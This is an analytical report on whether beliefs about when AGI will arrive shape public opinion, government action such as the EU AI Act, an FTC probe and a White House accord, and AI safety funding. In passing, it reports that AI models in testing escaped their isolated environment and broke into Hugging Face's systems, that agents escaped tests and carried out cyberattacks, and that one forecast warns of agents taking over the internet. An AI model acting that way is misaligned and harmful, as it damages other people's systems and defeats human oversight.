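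These effects may be smaller than those of a first encounter with AI, because the control group had ChatGPT accounts too. But only 30% of participants used ChatGPT weekly, and 23% never used it, so most were still beginners.

This experiment is a rare case in which two groups differed in their contact with a product but were exposed to the same public forecasts and company revenues. It suggests that successful products can change policy preferences without making people more afraid for their jobs. They may even reduce support for regulation, which short timelines are usually thought to increase. The researchers didn't ask when participants expected AGI, so using ChatGPT could also have shortened their timelines. But if changed timelines had been the main reason policy preferences changed, perceived job risk would probably have changed too.

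A field experiment that began in February 2023 had a different result. The researchers paid more than 1,500 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a member of staff had. They also varied whether workers got the better-paid task they wanted. The workers rated the tone of eight expert comments. Some read comments that were mostly positive about AI, some read comments that were mostly negative about AI, and others read comments about fashion.

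Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers whether governments should let algorithms make decisions about parole, food stamps, police patrols and visas. Having an algorithm as a boss made no difference to their answers, whether or not it had given them the task they wanted. But workers who had rated positive comments about AI supported government use of algorithms slightly more than those who had read about fashion did.

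The null result for algorithmic bosses is more informative than the one for arrival dates because the researchers checked that workers had noticed the treatment. When an algorithm had assigned the task, 73% of workers correctly said so, compared with 10% who named an algorithm when a person had assigned it. Workers given their task by an algorithm were also less satisfied and put in less effort, but they didn't apply the experience to public policy.

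Contact with AI changed people's policy views in the British experiment but not in the American one, where reading a text did. So experience doesn't always persuade people more than reading does. People may respond mainly to information relevant to the question they are answering. Half an hour with ChatGPT shows someone how useful it is, which is relevant to whether the government should limit it, but losing a $3 task to an algorithm reveals little about whether algorithms would make good parole decisions.

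### Good and bad effects instead of dates

Short texts about AI can also change policy views directly. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some participants to read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, the optimistic version predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and the balanced version combined the two. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

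| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |

None of the statements varied when AI would arrive, so the experiment doesn't test timeline beliefs, but it does help explain Menon and Zhang's null result. That result could mean that people don't change their policy views after reading a few paragraphs, but these results make that explanation less likely. The effects were also too small for Menon and Zhang's experiment to detect reliably. With 610 people in each group, a true effect of 4 points would fail to reach statistical significance about seven times in ten.

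The wording of the policy question may also matter. Battiston and colleagues first asked about intervention in general, and the statements' effects differed most on that question. When participants chose specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Menon and Zhang's three main policies were all specific. Someone could want the government to act on AI but see no reason to favour a basic income.

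People also seem more willing to restrict technology than to compensate those who lose from it. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues cite a study by Gallego and others (2022) in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. If this pattern is general, support for basic income and retraining is a poor measure of how people respond to short timelines. Support for limits on automation is a better measure, but earlier arrival dates didn't increase that either.

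Newer trials mostly don't study arrival dates. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to survey about 3,500 to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Their six treatments cover how to use AI, job losses, job opportunities, biased algorithms, privacy and global competition. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology as either a substitute for workers or a complement to them. Neither registration includes results or a treatment that varies the arrival date. A third registered trial, *Anticipating AI*, is closer to this report's question because it concerns beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, but the researchers are hiding its design until the trial ends so that participants can't learn it.

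### From survey answers to budgets and laws

Even a perfect estimate of how timeline beliefs affect public opinion would not show how they affect policy decisions. A senator may ignore voters on an issue that few of them vote on, or act on a briefing that voters never saw. Surveys of officials would give more direct evidence about those decisions.

Managers are closer to decisions about buying AI, and they do seem to respond to information about its effects. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,000 managers in the US and UK for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. Videos about AI displacing workers reduced the managers' intended adoption of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short treatment. The effect is also in the opposite direction to an investment boom driven by excitement about powerful AI. But these managers were deciding whether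 to use AI in their own organisations, which is very different from deciding whether to build data centres.

Attitudes to job policies may not carry over to AI safety rules either. A voter who wants retraining is worried about wages, while requiring developers to test dangerous models addresses different harms. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes a University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. Even after reading warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The study measured concern, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would increase support for safety rules.

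People also state support more readily than they act on it. In the three-country experiment, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org. An experiment could therefore find a real effect of timelines on survey answers even if timelines hardly change what people do.

One paragraph in a survey has little influence compared with years of news, colleagues' opinions and daily use of AI. Public opinion about AI and jobs has changed considerably since Menon and Zhang described expectations about automation as remarkably stable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. The poll didn't cover when they expected this to happen. Because nobody randomised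 what Americans saw that year, better products, layoffs and executives' warnings could each have caused the change.

A better experiment would recruit people who work on budgets or legislation and ask when they expect AGI. Half would read a detailed case for an early date and half an equally detailed case for a late one. This would require no deception, because respected forecasters hold both views. The researchers would ask about dates and policies again several weeks later. If expected dates had moved by five years but support for safety rules hadn't changed, a weak treatment would be an unlikely explanation for the null result.

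## Government decisions after product launches and AI incidents

Researchers can randomly assign AGI dates to survey participants but not to governments. They can instead study governments' drafts, votes, speeches and dated announcements, which help to show why officials acted. In the four cases below, these records mention new products, current capabilities and AI incidents much more often than AGI arrival dates. This is weaker evidence against the influence of timeline beliefs than it seems, because officials rarely needed to mention an arrival date to get what they wanted.

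### How process tracing works

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events. They list the possible causes, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for that evidence in the sequence of events and the reasons people recorded at the time.

Researchers check explanations of government decisions with tests named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that must exist if the explanation is right. For example, a cause must come before its effect, so a government can't have opened an investigation because of something it learned a month later. Passing this test proves little, because many other things also happened earlier. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that is rare but hard to explain any other way, such as a confidential cabinet paper that recommends a law because AGI is likely by 2030. Governments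 keep most such papers secret, so failing to find one hardly counts against the explanation.

Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if beliefs caused the decision ÷ chance of it if they didn't)

Suppose we start at 50% confidence that timeline beliefs caused a decision, and use invented probabilities for two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Chance if beliefs caused the decision | Chance if they didn't | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
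|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had heard early AGI forecasts before deciding | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A decision paper cites an early date | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The second row holds only if officials mean what they write. An official may cite an early date to justify a policy she already wanted, so it also matters when she first supported the policy.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

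*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials from US counties, cities and townships. The researchers put the same questions to 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. The table shows the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

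| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |

The overall increase was statistically significant. Support rose much more among Republicans, but the difference between the parties was not significant in a regression that adjusted for officials' characteristics.

ChatGPT came out before the increase in support, so it passes the hoop test as a cause. But GPT-4, the image generator Stable Diffusion, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and a widely publicised open letter calling for a pause in AI development also came out before the increase. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. They also surveyed different officials each year, so some of the change may come from differences in who answered. However, the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans,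 which should have lowered support.

Even if ChatGPT caused the whole increase, the survey can't show whether officials were responding to its abilities, its popularity, the publicity or a change in when they expected AGI. Comparing officials who had used ChatGPT with those who had only read about it would help more, though those who chose to try it probably differed in other ways too.

The survey asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, but not when powerful AI would arrive. If officials had come to expect powerful AI sooner, they should have expected more of its effects in those years and given more extreme answers. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in answers about any of the 17 effects. This seems to count against the timeline explanation, but they corrected for testing many questions at once, which makes modest changes hard to detect.

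Without that correction, the 95% confidence intervals for six of the 17 changes exclude zero, when chance alone would produce about one such result. All six changes were pessimistic, with officials expecting fewer jobs, lower incomes, a worse quality of life, a weaker economy, weaker democracy and more misinformation. On a separate question, the share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative overall rose from 35% to 55%. Officials therefore probably did become more worried, which could have increased support for regulation whether or not they expected AI sooner.

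Support for specific policies, such as a tax on robots or stronger antitrust law, did not change significantly. Most officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. State legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, but only 14 became law. Concern about AI and even a surge of bills are therefore poor predictors of government action.

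### General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

The drafts of the European Union's AI Act allow a better test because they show what legislators proposed before and after ChatGPT. The European Commission's original proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, which means systems such as large language models that people can use for many tasks.

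| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, which then chaired the Council | Named, but mostly exempt |
| May 2022 | Draft by France, the next chair | Some duties if the system could have high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Position of the Council (national governments) | Similar duties, with details to follow later |
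| June 2023 | Position of the European Parliament | Duties for developers of the underlying models |
| December 2023 | Agreement between the institutions | Duties for all such models, and more for the most capable |

The Council of the EU adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but member states' ambassadors had already approved the text on 18 November, and the French draft was six months older. The launch came too late to be the reason the EU began to regulate general-purpose AI, so that explanation fails the hoop test. The launch can still explain why the rules changed in 2023, when legislators shifted their focus from how people might use a system to the model itself.

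In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act called for a world summit on advanced AI because it was developing faster than expected. This reason is close to a timeline belief, since people who are surprised by the speed of progress often start to expect AGI sooner. But the members were reacting to systems that already existed, and they could have wanted stricter rules without having any view on AGI.

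The final law's criteria also depend on current capability, not on how far away AGI is. A model counts as a "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Timeline beliefs may have had an earlier influence through campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that warns of extreme risks from AI, had been pressing the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. Showing that this pressure mattered would require notes in which the Slovenian or French drafters gave the institute's arguments as their reason. Even then, the drafters might have accepted its proposals because GPT-3 was already available to developers.

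But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The final duties were a compromise, so their strength is a poor measure of how worried legislators were.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation started before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If so, the disclosure can't have caused the investigation,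 even though the FTC's confirmation came after it.

Other reports of the start date are vague but compatible. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* puts the start in the summer. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites the New York Post's account that the investigation had been running for months. These accounts can all be true if the FTC began between early June and 21 July, 10 to 17 weeks before it confirmed the investigation. If Walker's account is off by a few weeks, the disclosure could still have been a cause of the investigation.

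Incidents could still have played a part. Companies may have told officials about some of them before telling the public, and officials can open an investigation for one reason and expand it for another. In late September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was reportedly preparing formal demands for documents and testimony. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped tests and carried out cyberattacks.

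The FTC's stated reason for its probe is weak evidence of what prompted it. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The agency's legal powers cover exactly these things, so it would probably give the same reason whatever had prompted the probe.

Ferguson's opinions suggest that he was not acting on a belief in short timelines. He accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. He could distrust the companies' motives and still think AGI is close, but his complaint was mainly about competition.

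Amodei's September forecast can't have started the investigation either, because the investigation was already under way when he made it. He warned that, without a slowdown, within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

### The White House accord

The day before the FTC's confirmation, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee.

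The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* explains that "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's new name for AI. He ordered the government to adopt the name on the same day, so it covers today's chatbots too. The title therefore isn't evidence that the government expects AI far beyond human ability.

ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the accord's text. Soon after the signing, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports his stated aim of keeping America in the lead. The table sorts the reasons that the signatories and people around them gave.

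| Kind of reason | In the text that ANI quotes | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival dates | – | Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months |
| Demonstrated capability | Controls on cyber, biological and chemical threats | A June executive order on security |
| Incidents | Models must not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Basu's account of the accord |
| Economic rivalry | – | Trump's aim for the Super Intelligence Force |
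| Industry lobbying | – | Amodei's and Altman's calls for government guardrails |
| Public trust | Safe development should build trust with customers and the public | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on safety as the way to earn trust |

The clause about hacking is the strongest evidence for any of these causes, because a promise that the companies' own models won't break into other people's systems is hard to explain without the incidents that summer. By contrast, the companies could have promised to guard against biological weapons at any time in the previous three years. They repeated a version of the hacking promise in December.

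AI's growing capability had drawn the White House's attention before OpenAI's July disclosure. The White House's June order in the table, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, argues that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new national security questions. Growing capability therefore explains why the government was already interested, while the incidents may explain why the accord came in September and covers hacking.

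The last row of the table gives a commercial reason. Companies that sell AI want customers to trust it, and a promise of outside audits may help. Walker notes that the new rules resembled what the companies were already doing. Signing therefore required little change, and a small benefit would have been enough to persuade them. Trump, who also wanted to avoid stricter regulation, gave up little too.

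The lack of an arrival date in the text is only weak evidence that beliefs about dates didn't matter. Earlier in September, Trump had called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", while Amodei was warning about the coming year. Any document that both men would sign had to leave out the date. Trump appears to believe in something like transformative AI, because he says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but he gives no date and uses the claim to argue against holding AI back.

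The government has continued to follow up on the accord. On 4 October, Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the new task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They aim to have minimum standards in place and to have held the first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027. Such short deadlines would suit officials who expect AGI within two years, but also officials who want to prevent another break-in.

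Other governments gave similar reasons when they agreed to commitments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The United States did not sign. The signatories cite dangerous misuse, the growing autonomy of AI models and the possible loss of human control, and want evaluations to keep pace with advances in capability. They also call for urgent results but don't mention when they expect AGI, and here too, including a date could have put off some signatories.

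### Officials who expect AGI soon

Some officials have spoken publicly about short AI timelines. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected this around 2050. She concluded that the next budget, which starts in 2028, had to respond faster to change.

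Her speech is close to direct evidence that timeline beliefs influenced a government decision, because she used a date to justify a choice about public money. However, the Commission had already called for a more flexible budget in February 2025, for reasons that included war and other unexpected crises, so the forecast probably wasn't the original reason for the proposal, though it may have strengthened the case. When critics asked for the forecast's source, the Commission pointed partly to public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, so any timeline beliefs that influenced the budget came partly from people with AI products to sell.

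Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He had seen the government's internal discussions, so his opinion is better evidence of what officials believed than a median Metaculus forecast. But he said this after leaving office, and it doesn't show what he or his colleagues believed when they made earlier decisions.

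ChatGPT cannot have caused the best-known of those decisions, because the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Beliefs about future AI are a natural explanation, since there were few popular AI products to react to, but not the only one. Three weeks before the restrictions, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had argued that the US should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Someone who thought AGI was 30 years away could agree with him, since the same chips are useful for weapons design and surveillance.

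Rivalry also appears in one of the few official proposals that mention AGI. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commissioners evidently took AGI seriously, but they could have wanted the US to acquire it first whether they expected it in 2028 or 2045.

### Policies for short and long timelines

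Even people who firmly expect powerful AI soon may not support policies that reveal this belief. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 405* in March 2025 that he expected powerful AI soon, probably during Trump's current term. Yet he had so far supported only policies that would also be useful if it came much later, including independent testing of AI, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies.

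Clark worried that these policies would not be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027. Very short timelines might justify extreme security inside laboratories, mandatory third-party testing before release, or dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. He had hesitated over these measures because each could backfire if the forecast was wrong. For example, strict security would slow research, and officials who had heard false alarms might ignore later warnings.

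Some invented numbers show why a policy that works on any timeline reveals so little about the people who chose it. Suppose monitoring the economy brings a benefit of 10 whether powerful AI arrives soon or late. Mandatory testing brings a benefit of 30 if AI arrives soon, but costs 10 if it arrives late. With a probability p of early arrival, the expected value of mandatory testing is

30p − 10(1 − p) = 40p − 10

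This is positive only if p is above 25%. An official who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 80% would both pay for the monitoring, so nobody could infer their beliefs from that decision. Only the second would support mandatory testing. An official whose p rose from 5% to 20% would still oppose it, so a large change in beliefs can leave every decision the same.

By this standard, the decisions of late 2026 are weak evidence of beliefs about timelines. Outside auditors, common evaluation methods and incident reports are useful whenever AGI arrives. The Paris signatories also promised ways to shut down models during training, a simple precaution that even someone who doubts it will ever be needed could support. A government could make testing mandatory because of a recent cyberattack rather than a belief that AGI is near. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models,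 under rules that don't refer to AGI's arrival.

Amodei's request that the industry slow down depends much more on when the danger will arrive. Slowing AI development would delay revenue and useful products, which would be hard to justify if the danger were decades away. He supported the request with a forecast for the next 6 to 12 months, but the White House accord doesn't include a slowdown. Trump may not have believed the forecast, or he may have believed it but feared losing the lead to China more. If a government imposed a costly slowdown and said it did so because it expected the danger soon, that would be much better evidence that timeline beliefs drive policy.

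## Where money for AI safety came from and why it was given

Unlike most officials, donors to AI safety often publish their timelines and their reasons for giving, so if timeline beliefs directly affect spending, the effect should be easiest to see in their grants. These beliefs seem to have changed what donors fund and how fast they decide, but the size of their budgets has depended at least as much on their wealth and on how many good projects they could find.

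### Wealth and two shares

By definition, a donor's giving to AI safety in any year is

AI safety giving = wealth × share of wealth given away × share of gifts that goes to AI safety

Financial markets affect the donor's wealth. Timeline beliefs mainly affect the two shares, because someone who expects AGI soon may want to give money away sooner and take some of it from other causes. The identity is always true, so it can't explain why giving changed, but it shows which factor changed.

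Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, publishes enough figures to show how this works. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy set a new budget for its "longtermist" grants, which covered AI risk, pandemics and support for the community working on such problems. It asked how much it could spend each year before its capital ran out. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor who wants to spend everything in N years can give away this share of the initial capital each year:

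annual share = 5% ÷ (1 − 1.05^−N)

| Years until the money runs out | Share of initial capital given each year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 5 | 23.1% |

Open Philanthropy used the 50-year and 20-year figures and assumed that longtermist causes would receive 30% to 50% of the money. Each billion dollars of capital therefore supported between $17 million (5.5% × 30%) and $40 million (8% × 50%) of longtermist grants a year.

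The table also shows that a change in timelines matters more when the timeline is already short. A donor who shortens her plan from 50 years to 20 gives 46% more each year, while one who shortens it from ten years to five gives 78% more. Market movements can outweigh either change. If her capital halves, she has to shorten a 20-year plan to less than eight years to keep giving the same amount each year.

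Donors don't always cut their giving when markets fall, though. Berger (2023) reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. It still recommended more than $650 million in grants across all causes, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, so its grants roughly tripled as a share of its year-end assets. This can be explained without shorter AI timelines, because Open Philanthropy had already planned to double its giving, and it allocated $350 million that year to GiveWell-recommended charities, which mostly work on global health.

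Berger also writes that the number and size of good opportunities had mostly limited longtermist spending until then. As long as that was true, a richer or more worried donor would not have given much more.

### Totals for 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) adds figures for technical research and for all causes. The 2024 total for all causes is inferred from the 2025 total, which was just over 50% higher.

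| $ millions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (full-year forecast) |
| of which technical research | 46 | 157 | – |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 (part of the year) |
| All causes | about 670 | over 1,000 | – |

AI safety commitments were 2.1 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. Total giving grew by a factor of about 1.5, and AI safety's share of it rose from about 25% to 35%, a factor of 1.4. The larger total accounts for a little over half of the growth in AI safety commitments, and the shift towards AI safety accounts for the rest. Timeline beliefs may have affected both, but greater wealth and new donors also contributed to the larger total. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the 2025 total, over twice as much as in 2024.

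The 2026 figure probably overstates the growth in what safety organisations can spend each year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It has also approved more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Coefficient Giving counts the full value of each grant in the year of approval, the 2026 total includes money for 2027 and later.

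Totals for the whole field are much less certain. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses Coefficient Giving's public grants, because its compiler doesn't know the total for the non-public ones. Adding up several funders' reports can also count the same dollar twice, once when a large donor gives it to a smaller fund and again when that fund gives it to a researcher. Philanthropic totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on testing institutes.

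### What the FTX prize promised

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that would change its views on AI. Beckstead, who led the fund, published the probabilities he would have to reach before it paid out. He defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a similar degree.

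| Claim | Beckstead's probability | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Loss of control over AGI ruins humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The announcement is unusually good evidence that a donor thought timelines mattered, because Beckstead wrote it before he knew what the entries would argue. He said better answers would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)", but he didn't say which grants would grow or shrink at each threshold. If he had come to think AGI had a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, the fund might have given more to AI safety, or given the same amount to different projects.

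Beckstead explained the wide gaps between thresholds by saying that large changes in probability would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. Forecasters could therefore have raised his estimate from 20% to 40% without making him confident that the grants should change.

A prize is more convincing than a statement because it costs money, but this one was small compared with the grants. A $1.5 million prize would be worthwhile if the winning argument made $300 million in grants at least 0.5% more effective. A donor could therefore offer the prize while expecting a new timeline to change only a few grants.

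Beckstead based his timeline on the view that computers would eventually do what brains do and on how fast hardware and algorithms might improve, not on AI products. He described his probability of AGI arriving in a given year as falling steadily until it is half as high in 2100 as in 2022. With a total of 60%, that means a fall from roughly 1% to 0.5% a year. Recent progress in deep learning had impressed him but hadn't changed this estimate much. People evidently don't need short timelines to put a lot of money into AI safety, since AI was still one of the fund's top priorities even though Beckstead saw an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2043.

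It's also unclear how easily anyone could have changed the fund's views, because FTX collapsed before the contest's deadline. A commenter under the announcement pointed out that outside reviewers had already disagreed with the reports Beckstead relied on. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Another commenter, who had written one of the reports, replied that the reviews were more favourable overall than the quotations suggested.

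Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) replaced the FTX prize with a much smaller one, totaling $225,000. Open Philanthropy gave one of the first prizes to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for arguing that bond markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. It also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Its AI safety giving still grew rapidly afterward. It might have grown faster without these arguments, but an argument clearly didn't have to change the budget to win a prize.

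### The reasons donors give

The head of AI safety and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the recent increase in funding. One is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The other is that many new donors may soon enter the field, so organisations need to grow now to use that money well later.

Coefficient Giving's belief about timelines is evidence of its motive, but it also partly mediates the effect of AI products and revenue on its budget. Its timelines shortened largely because of better AI systems, coding agents, daily use of AI and "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies". The statement doesn't show how much Coefficient Giving would have spent if the products had been the same but its staff had still expected AGI in 2045. The post also says that most of its work is worth doing even under long timelines, which suggests that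 it would still have spent something.

Comparing AI safety with other causes gives a little evidence about why its funding grew. AI safety commitments are on track to be about six times as high in 2026 as in 2024, and biosecurity grants had already grown fivefold partway through 2026. Coefficient Giving is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare. Belief in shorter AI timelines might explain some of the growth in biosecurity, since AI could help people design dangerous pathogens, but it gives donors little reason to spend more on global health or farm animal welfare. A richer or more generous donor better explains the growth across causes.

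Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also writes in his letter that in early 2025 his staff saw that more capable AI made safety experiments more useful. Researchers had previously lacked promising approaches, but now they mainly lacked money and colleagues. Coefficient Giving responded with an open call for proposals, and its grants for technical safety research rose by $111 million in 2025. If this increase is counted the same way as the AI safety total, it makes up about 60% of the total's growth that year. A capability gain can therefore increase safety funding by creating better projects, even if no donor changes their timeline.

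Some decisions would be hard to explain unless the funder took short timelines seriously. In 2025 Coefficient Giving started a team led by Claire Zabel to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Such a team has no obvious use to a funder that dismisses that possibility. Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations, and approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute 12 days after first speaking with him. Faster approval is useful on any timeline, but people who expect transformative AI to be decades away have less reason to hurry.

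80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because AGI might arrive by 2030. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing the effect of timeline beliefs alone. The charity had ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, so its concern about the risk wasn't new, and it moved staff time towards AGI without needing a donor to have more money. But its readers' interest in AI had grown since ChatGPT, which could have encouraged the same decision. Open Philanthropy had also paid for its marketing and general work, so the charity wasn't independent of the funders.

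### How far to trust them

Donors have to recruit people, even though they have no shareholders to impress. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is a job advertisement, and the post about urgent scaling ends by asking people to start new projects. Both appeals are more persuasive if AGI seems close. The writers may be sincere, but they had reason to emphasise short timelines over less exciting influences on their giving, such as a good year in the stock market.

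Admissions that don't help with recruitment deserve more weight. Berger writes that he was sceptical for years of his colleagues' work on AI, and that people with short timelines have predicted progress much better than he did. He adds that extrapolating from recent progress, as he now does, can drive bubbles. It's hard to see what he would gain by inventing this.

Berger's letter also shows that beliefs about AI progress and budgets for AI giving can be only loosely connected. In March 2026 he already thought that continued rapid progress was the most likely outcome, but he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Two months later, the job advertisement put expected AI grants from Good Ventures at around $1 billion, nearly three times the 2025 total from all donors. In the meantime, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.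 Coefficient Giving had also simplified its approval process that spring. Either could have raised the forecast even if nobody had changed their AGI timeline further.

The January 2023 budget is more revealing than any of these statements because it records how staff decided what to fund. They ranked almost every grant from the previous 18 months by how much they would want to make it if they could make only one. They then chose a cut-off that allowed a sustainable rate of spending, using what Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, called "a heavy dose of intuition". The procedure, as described, did not use an AGI date. Timelines could still have affected the rankings, but the size of the budget depended on the funder's capital and how long it wanted that capital to last.

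### The collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022 because of fraud, not developments in AI. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead said the prizes would probably never be paid. In the identity, the donor's wealth had fallen to zero, so its beliefs no longer affected how much it could give.

This is the clearest case for separating the causes of AI safety funding in the field's history. Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier between July and December that year, which should have increased giving if timeline beliefs had any effect, but one of the largest funders disappeared.

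The loss also affected organisations that had never received money from FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments that month, explaining that it would have to choose among more applicants while its own capital had shrunk and the field had kept growing. When it lifted the pause, it estimated that only about 55% of its recent longtermist grants by dollar value would have met the new standard, with a plausible range of 40% to 70%.

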